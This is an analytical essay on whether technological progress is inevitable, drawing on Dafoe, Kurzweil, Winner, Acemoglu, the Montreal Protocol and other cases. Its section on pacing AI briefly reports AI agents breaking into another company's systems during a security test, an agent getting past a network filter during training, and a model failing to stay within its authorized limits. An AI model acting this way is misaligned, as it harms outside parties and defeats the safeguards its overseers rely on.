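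Kelly believes inventions come roughly on schedule, and estimates that even Einstein was only about ten years ahead of his rivals. But he doesn't extend this belief to Kurzweil's forecast. In The Technium, he expects technology to bring about a deep but gradual change that people will recognize only afterwards.

### When rivalry forces a choice

Simultaneous invention doesn't explain why a society would adopt a technology that many of its members dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) and put it more plainly in an interview with 80,000 Hours ten years later.

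Earlier writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Historians who then studied particular inventions found people with competing ideas rather than any such force, and many came to regard "technological determinism" as a mistake. Dafoe thinks each side was right about what it studied, because scholars tend to find choice when they examine single decisions and trends when they examine centuries. He compares this to studying water, where the wind explains the ripples but not the tides.

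He attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. Every group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. The technology may then spread everywhere even if most people would have preferred a world without it.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gunmaking under central control, and for about two centuries the country largely did without new firearms. Dafoe overstates this when he says the Japanese forgot the technology, since gunsmiths went on making some matchlocks. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Japan had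 been able to limit firearms only while stronger states left it alone, which they did for a long time partly because islands are hard to invade.

The larger the advantage, the faster this pressure builds. If one state's economy grows by 3 percent a year and its neighbour's by 2 percent, the first economy takes about 71 years to double in size relative to the second. A state that refuses a technology with that effect has decades to reconsider, whereas Japan had about a year when faced with Perry's cannon.

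Rivalry also leaves many choices open. It does not favour one of two designs that work equally well, such as cars built for driving on the left or on the right. It puts little pressure on anyone to adopt a technology if refusing it brings no disadvantage, or if another technology gives the same benefit. Rivals may even agree to do without a technology if each can check that the others comply. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that Britain doesn't choose its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe replies that national security arguments still influence domestic politics, but he grants that military competition has declined.

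The pressure seems to vary over time as well. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad find that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states, which increases competition. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the rate of adoption, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict. But the finding implies that adoption depends on international politics, which governments can change. It also concerns the spread of existing technologies, so it doesn't explain why anyone invents new ones.

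### Twenty teams

The arguments for inevitability from competition and from simultaneous invention both rely on many groups working on a technology, so that if one gives up, another will carry on. How much each extra group raises the chance that the technology is developed depends on whether the groups act independently.

Suppose that 20 teams try to build a device within a decade, and each has a 10 percent chance of success. Each fails with a probability of 0.9, so if the teams are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

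1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Although any given team will probably fail, at least one will probably build the device by the end of the decade. The chance that two or more succeed is about 61 percent, so a historian would often find simultaneous inventors.

Now suppose one funder pays for all 20 teams and makes them build the same design, which has a 10 percent chance of working. The teams all succeed or fail together, so the chance of getting the device falls from 88 percent to 10 percent.

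A law that binds everyone has a similar effect. If there is a 50 percent chance that legislators will ban the work and enforce the ban, the chance of success falls to 44 percent. Having a thousand teams instead of 20 would raise it only to 50 percent, because the ban would stop the extra teams too.

Time makes up for some of this. If the single funder tries a new design every decade, each with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works within a century is about 65 percent. Putting one decision-maker in charge therefore affects when an invention is made more than whether it is ever made. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and a century-long ban would break that assumption.

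Real teams fall between these cases. Bell, Gray and Meucci could each work with cheap materials and little help. The makers of the most advanced computer chips all buy their lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so a decision by that company or its government can affect every one of them. The old lists of simultaneous inventions are therefore a poor guide to technologies that depend on a few suppliers.

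### Kurzweil on regulation and relinquishment

Kurzweil's position is more moderate than "inevitable" suggests. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a post by Alan on the website LifeArchitect, reprints much of the chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* in which Kurzweil answers his critics. Kurzweil grants there that nobody can reliably predict which company, product or technical standard will succeed. He compares information technology to a gas, in which physicists can predict the pressure but not the path of any one molecule. He therefore claims that progress will keep to a schedule but leaves its form open.

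A forecast about many separate projects, like an insurer's forecast of fire claims, works only while nothing affects all of them at once. A law or a large public budget can change the overall outcome without controlling any single project.

Kurzweil writes that regulation has so far had little measurable effect on the trends he discusses. He compares even disputes such as the one over stem-cell research to "stones in a stream", with progress flowing around them. In January 2020 he said that such debates hadn't held up any of these technologies for even a week. But his best data concern the price and power of computers, which governments had hardly tried to restrict when he wrote the book, so they are weak evidence that nobody could stop the trend.

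Kurzweil also allows for one exception, writing that the forces behind technical progress will only grow "absent a worldwide totalitarian state". In such a state, one authority would decide for all 20 teams. Kurzweil thinks nothing less would be enough, but a group of governments could also decide for everyone if together they controlled something every team needed.

Elsewhere in the book he argues for "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous applications while continuing with the field as a whole. His example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, under which researchers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In October 2005, weeks after the book came out, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza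 virus had been a mistake.

Joy had gone further in a 2000 essay, where he suggested giving up whole areas of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Kurzweil opposes such broad bans. He thinks they would deprive people of cures and other benefits, could be enforced only by a totalitarian government, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He also worries that responsible researchers would no longer develop defences against misuse. A review in h+ Magazine highlights his related point that holding technology back can expose humanity to existential risks, such as an asteroid that people lack the means to deflect.

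These are serious reasons not to impose a broad ban, but most of them concern the harm it would do and don't show that it is impossible. When Kurzweil says a ban would mean lost cures, for instance, he assumes that it would delay the research. In supporting narrow restrictions, he also assumes that people can choose not to build some possible technologies. Premise 4 is then reduced to the claim that such restrictions won't slow the overall trend, and whether that is true depends on how much of the trend they cover.

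### "The future of AI is already written"

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the stronger claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever people choose now. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare civilization to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. On this view, companies will inevitably build AI systems that replace human workers entirely, because such systems will be more useful than tools that assist workers. For example, a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present, while a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in.

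Barnett and colleagues support this with simultaneous inventions and with the timing of AI. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly argues that some of the central ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful, and that once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could have tried them. This is good evidence that an invention becomes likely within a certain period, but weaker evidence about what companies will do with it.

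They deal with apparent counterexamples by narrowing the claim. Countries could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do the same job for nearly the same price, whereas nothing can replace nuclear weapons. They also argue that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a significant advantage, so the fact that nobody has developed it within a generation is weak evidence against them. They conclude that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This narrower claim is much more plausible than the claim that the whole future is fixed. But it risks becoming circular if people decide that an advantage was too small only after seeing that a society managed without the technology. Their own example of nuclear weapons also doesn't show that everyone will adopt a technology that offers an overwhelming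 advantage, since only nine states have them.

In each of the essay's examples of failed restrictions, some authorities tried to control something that people elsewhere could copy or make for themselves. Catholic monarchies censored printing but couldn't stop the spread of Protestantism, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery but smugglers took the designs abroad, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but gave up within about five years. These cases involve independent teams, so they don't show what would happen if all the main producers accepted the same rule. The essay also doesn't count restrictions that worked, so it's hard to tell how typical the failures are.

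Barnett and colleagues concede that people can choose whether to "hasten" full automation or wait for others to begin it, and they invite engineers to join them in speeding it up. If recruits can bring full automation forward, its date is not fixed. A delay could matter a great deal to people who would otherwise lose their jobs, even if automation came in the end.

Critics have attacked different parts of the essay. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can achieve differential technological development, speeding up some technologies relative to others. Dafoe thinks the idea is important but hard to carry out, because somebody would have to find two practical paths, foresee where each leads, and get people with resources to take the better one. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores that humanity may become better at acting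 together. He agrees that humanity coordinates poorly at present, but sees a trend towards more deliberate action. In terms of the 20 teams, he expects their decisions to become less independent.

Other critics accept more of the determinism but not what Barnett and colleagues infer from it. *Human agency at stake* holds that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, also describes himself as a kind of technological determinist, but he challenges Barnett and colleagues' optimistic conclusion. He argues that citizens won't necessarily live well if their governments no longer need their labour. They would have to rely on their rulers' kindness, or on whatever power they still had once their work was worth nothing.

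## How choices direct technology

People's choices determine many things about a technology that rivalry and simultaneous invention leave open. Governments and companies choose which problems to fund, trade bodies choose which designs to standardize, legislators choose what to permit, and buyers choose what to adopt.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner asks who gets to make these choices. His best example, from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), is the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California, a public university, developed it from the late 1940s onwards, and plant breeders supplied tomatoes tough enough to survive it. The machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford one. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the late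 1970s, although the crop grew. Winner objects that public money went into a problem that large growers wanted solved, and that the people who stood to lose had no say. He doesn't suspect a plot against farm workers.

In *Are Humans Obsolete?* (2002), Winner discusses writers, including Kurzweil, who expect intelligent machines or redesigned people to replace humanity and present this as the next stage of evolution. Winner treats it as a project that particular people favour and that the rest of society may debate and refuse. He is right that a forecast can serve as advocacy, but a forecaster who wants something to happen may still be correct that it will.

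Michael Bess, who argues that humanity has no fixed destiny, thinks people have real but limited room for choice. In an interview with Kuryla (2016), in *Long May We Run*, he says that nature constrains people and that they constantly undermine one another's efforts. He compares technology to a river that nobody can stop but people can channel. Barnett and colleagues used their image of a stream to argue the opposite. Real rivers partly support both views. In 1900 engineers reversed the Chicago River, which now drains towards the Mississippi instead of into Lake Michigan, but its water still runs downhill.

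Bess also told Kuryla that competition and the pursuit of profit will make automation irresistible for most businesses. He proposes responding with a new way of sharing the wealth the machines produce. His claim that the future is open therefore applies, in the case of automation, more to what societies do with the technology than to whether companies adopt it.

### How the bicycle got its shape

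The best-known study of how people settle a design is *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984), sociologists who wanted to study machines the way their colleagues had begun to study scientific knowledge. They reject the idea that science discovers things and technology merely applies them. They describe two American attempts to measure where new technology comes from. Project Hindsight, which the Defense Department funded, traced most of it to engineering and to projects with a set mission. Project TRACES, which the National Science Foundation funded in response, traced most of it to basic research. Each result supported its sponsor's own spending, and Pinch and Bijker warn against drawing firm conclusions from either study.

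Pinch and Bijker's method starts with the people who have a stake in a design. In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, with its pedals fixed directly to a huge front wheel. Each turn of the pedals carried the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel, about 4.4 metres if the wheel was 1.4 metres across. A bigger wheel therefore made the bicycle faster, but it also put the rider higher off the ground and made falls more dangerous. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists the groups involved, among them manufacturers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. Young men liked a machine that took nerve to ride, while many women and older people saw it as unsafe. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility for the way the same machine can mean different things to different groups.

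Manufacturers tried many designs over the next two decades. A chain drive removed the need for a large wheel, since a 0.7-metre wheel that turns twice for each turn of the pedals also covers 4.4 metres. John Dunlop offered the air tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration, but according to *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the case, few people liked it. Engineers found it troublesome, others found it ugly, and sporting cyclists didn't mind vibration. When riders began to win races on it, these cyclists accepted it as a way to go faster. After 1898 people took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted. Pinch and Bijker call this end to the argument "closure".

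Bijker concludes that design stops because the relevant groups accept that a thing works for them, not because it works "in some objective sense" (*The Social Construction of Technology*). The tyre's history supports only part of this conclusion. What people wanted from a bicycle determined which property of the tyre mattered, but the tyre won races because it was faster on the roads and tracks of the time, and negotiation could not have made a slower tyre win. One history also can't show that different cyclists would have ended up with a different bicycle.

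The recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back with the pedals in front, is better evidence that a decision can affect which design succeeds. In 1933 Francis Faure rode one 45.055 kilometres in an hour, beating a record of 44.247 kilometres that had stood since 1914. The next year the Union Cycliste Internationale, which governs the sport, barred recumbents from its races and records. Manufacturers could no longer advertise them through race wins, which had helped to sell the air tyre, and recumbents have been rare ever since. The ban helped to keep the faster design from spreading, but it may not be the whole explanation, because recumbents are also harder to balance at low speed and harder to see in traffic.

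The committee also had much more power than any group of riders. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes a third stage of Pinch and Bijker's method, meant to account for such differences by connecting the way a design is settled to its wider social setting. Their bicycle study concentrates on the first two stages. Winner complained in 1993 that researchers who follow only the groups in a dispute will miss people nobody consulted, such as the tomato pickers.

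### How prices steer research

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu gives a more exact account of how inventors choose what to work on. He assumes that companies invent for profit and can choose which kind of worker or resource their inventions will make more productive. Goods made with scarce resources sell for more, which makes it profitable to invent things that use those resources. But an invention that works with abundant resources has more potential customers.

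Which force wins depends on how easily one resource can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is high when the replacement is easy. If *A* and *B* are the amounts of the two resources, and existing technology stays the same, then the profit from inventing for *A*, relative to the profit from inventing for *B*, rises in proportion to

(*A*/*B*)^((σ − 1)/σ).

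Suppose the number of university graduates doubles relative to other workers. Inventions for graduates then become about 41 percent more profitable relative to inventions for other workers if σ is 2, but half as profitable if σ is ½. Acemoglu uses the first case to suggest why so much technology of the late twentieth century favoured educated workers, whose numbers had grown quickly. Governments that expanded universities helped steer inventors towards this technology, though few intended to.

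In 2012 Acemoglu and three colleagues applied the model to pollution and found that a temporary policy could have permanent effects. Suppose that dirty engines perform at a level of 100 and clean ones at 50, that buyers want the better engine, and that whichever type companies work on improves by 10 percent a year. Without intervention, companies will work on dirty engines forever. If a subsidy moves their research to clean engines for eight years, these reach about 107. The government can then stop paying, because buyers now prefer clean engines and companies will keep improving them. The subsidy changes which type of engine improves, but not the amount of research or the rate of improvement.

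Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, looked for this effect in the car industry. They sorted several decades of patents from 80 countries into "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles. Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because taxes do, and carmakers sell in different countries. The researchers could therefore estimate the fuel price each company faced across its markets and see what it patented after that price changed.

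Aghion and colleagues found that companies facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. In the main estimates, a 10 percent higher price is associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. A company with 10 clean patents and 30 dirty ones would then have 11 clean and about 28 dirty, so its total would hardly change. Companies also tended to stay with the kind of technology they had worked on before, and other inventors' work encouraged this. The simulations suggest that this tendency is hard to overcome, since a tax that raised fuel prices by about 40 percent would have taken some fifteen years to bring clean patents level with dirty ones.

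This is good evidence that prices change what people invent, because it compares many companies that faced different prices in the same years. It is weaker evidence that people can deliberately direct technology, because governments set fuel taxes mostly to raise money, nobody chooses the world price of oil, and a patented invention may never be used in a car. Still, a legislature can use prices to change the mix of inventions without knowing in advance what they will be.

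### The plan behind Moore's law

The steadiest trend in Kurzweil's book also had a plan behind it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the expected period to two years. Intel couldn't keep to this pace alone, because each new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing machines from other companies, all ready at about the same time. A supplier that finished two years too early or too late would have no customers.

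Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law throughout the industry. They also helped to set up technology roadmaps, first for the United States and then for the world, which listed how small a chip's features should be in each coming year and which problems engineers still had to solve. Mollick (2006) describes in *Establishing Moore's Law* how the prediction became self-fulfilling. Companies that believed in the doubling spent whatever they thought it would take to keep up, and the rising research effort behind the law shows how much they spent.

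Kurzweil responds to this charge in *The Singularity Is Near*. He grants that the industry's roadmap is a good example of companies planning around a forecast, but argues that the exponential trends are much broader than Moore's law. He points to the four computing techniques that came before the integrated circuit. Magnetic disks also improved exponentially, and different engineers at different companies developed them, working on an entirely different technical problem.

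The reply shows that the roadmap didn't create the whole trend, because nobody in 1920 was trying to stay on Moore's curve. But the pace could still depend on what people decide, even if the curve is smooth. The makers of disks and of chips sold to the same computer companies, which wanted both to improve together. Many of the early machines also had government customers. Herman Hollerith built his tabulating machines for the American census of 1890, and the US Army paid for ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate the paths of artillery shells.

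A plan also can't guarantee that engineers will succeed. The industry's last international roadmap appeared in 2016. HPCwire reported that the people who compiled it expected the shrinking of transistors to hit "an economic wall" in 2021, though they insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time. The roadmaps coordinated companies for as long as the next advance was both possible and worth the money.

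In The Technium, Kevin Kelly asks the same question about space travel: was a curve of rising speeds a self-fulfilling prophecy, or did it reveal a deeper trend? The curve implied that people would soon reach the Moon, when even optimists expected no landing before 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, as the curve predicted, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. Later events favour a third explanation, that speeds rose because two governments were paying for the race to the Moon. The curve stopped once the race was won. NASA's share of American federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in the mid-1970s, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972.

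### Three cases of restraint

Steering a technology is easier than giving one up, so cases of restraint are a harder test of whether choices direct technology. People have held back each of these technologies, but for different reasons.

| Technology | What people stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | Choice or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Nearly all production | Governments, by treaty | Since 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Choice, which substitutes then made cheap |
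| Editing of human embryos | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Legislators, funders and scientific bodies | Since the 1990s in some countries, with a breach in 2018 | Choice, while the benefits are small |
| Supersonic airliners | Passenger flights | Congress and regulators, then two airlines | Since 2003 | Mostly cost |

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only halved production, but within five years they had agreed on a complete phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The substitutes therefore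 came partly from the policy, as the model of directed technical change would predict, and the policy came before they replaced CFCs.

Bess hopes for something similar with human bioengineering. Kuryla quotes him attributing the treaty to "the sheer awfulness of a nightmare scenario". But it also helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, that members could restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and that illicit emissions could be detected in the air. When factories in eastern China secretly made CFC-11 after 2012, monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped scientists locate the source, and emissions fell again. A government that secretly enhanced its citizens would be harder to catch, and unlike a maker of banned refrigerants, it might expect a lasting advantage over its rivals.

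Restraint on editing human embryos has depended more on many separate rules than on any single agreement. A European convention of 1997 forbids changes to the genome that children would inherit, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering trials of such changes. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing and none that explicitly allowed it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

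The technique was available and fairly cheap, so this restraint is a real choice. It has required little sacrifice so far, because editing can damage the wrong part of the genome, and most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The temptation would be much greater if editing could safely make children healthier or more intelligent than their parents. Investors seem to expect demand, since an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing.

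Supersonic airliners are weaker evidence that people can choose to reject a technology, because they were also expensive to run. In 1971 Congress stopped paying for Boeing's design, and two years later regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over American land because of the noise. Britain and France had already built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 carrying four times as many people. British Airways and Air France retired it after a fatal crash in 2000, a fall in air travel and rising maintenance bills.

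The ban on supersonic flight over land closed many routes that might have paid for a larger fleet, so the effects of cost and choice can't be fully separated. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban. If supersonic airliners return, whether they make money over land would show whether the ban held them back more than it appears or cost was the main obstacle.

### The attempt to pace AI

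The companies that develop AI provided a more direct test in 2026, because some of them said they wanted to go more slowly. Early that year, however, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company would behave this way if it believed that pausing would only let a competitor take its place.

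In July, during a security test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). On 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two steps need agreement from other companies and countries. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released its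 next model. This did not break a promise, because Amodei had not offered to stop alone.

OpenAI halted work again after an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in new safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

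The US government declined to make any of this a rule. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Also on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 25 September the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. On 30 September Google announced its own new model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access at first.

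These events show that a company can stop its most valuable work within days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody controls progress. The company may still have been acting in its own interests, because a model that breaks into other people's computers is a legal and commercial danger to whoever sells it. The industry as a whole did not stop, and the August pause was short. If a company's AI doubles in capability every four months, two weeks without progress leaves it about 8 percent behind where it would have been, a gap too small to see on a graph like Kurzweil's. Trump's refusal is not evidence that AI can't be slowed, because it was also a choice, and a different president could have chosen differently.

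### What competition cancels

A defender of premise 4, the claim that the acceleration doesn't depend on choices, can accept all of this and reply that individual choices are real but cancel out in total. Dafoe's account of competition explains how, since whoever holds back loses ground to whoever doesn't. Suppose that ten companies each spend $10 billion a year on a technology and one of them stops. If its customers and engineers move to the other nine, which then spend an extra $8 billion between them, total spending falls only from $100 billion to $98 billion. This is the strongest reply to the view that people direct technology, and Anthropic's change of policy suggests that the people running these companies take it seriously.

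But competition cancels only some choices. If a rule makes all ten companies halve their spending, the total falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, and no company gains on another. A fuel tax goes further, because it uses competition to achieve what the people who set it want. When fuel is expensive, a carmaker that ignores the price loses customers to one that sells more efficient cars. Companies may have little freedom under such pressure, but the result still depends heavily on a tax that somebody chose.

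How much a choice can achieve also depends on whether it is meant to change a technology's direction, pace or endpoint. Direction is the easiest to change, because customers who want transport or cold food don't much care which engine or refrigerant provides it. A law can therefore move companies from one to another without depriving anyone of the benefit. As the example of clean and dirty engines showed, a few years of pressure may be enough, because research on the new technology then continues without it.

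The pace of technology is harder to direct, because companies that slow down alone are easy to replace. It does respond to choices that cover most of the work, such as the American decision to pay for a Moon landing and then to stop. Under exponential growth, halving the growth rate doubles the time needed to reach any given level. If AI is on course to bring about the Singularity in 2045, Kurzweil's date, and governments halved its growth rate in 2026, the remaining 19 years would become 38. The Singularity would still arrive, but about a generation later, in 2064.

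Restraint changes the endpoint only if people keep refusing the technology for as long as it remains possible, and every later government agrees. The ban on CFCs may last that long, because hardly anyone now wants them. If a technology gives its owners wealth or military power, people would be tempted every year to break a ban on it. People could also change the endpoint without meaning to, through a disaster like the nuclear war that Bess fears.
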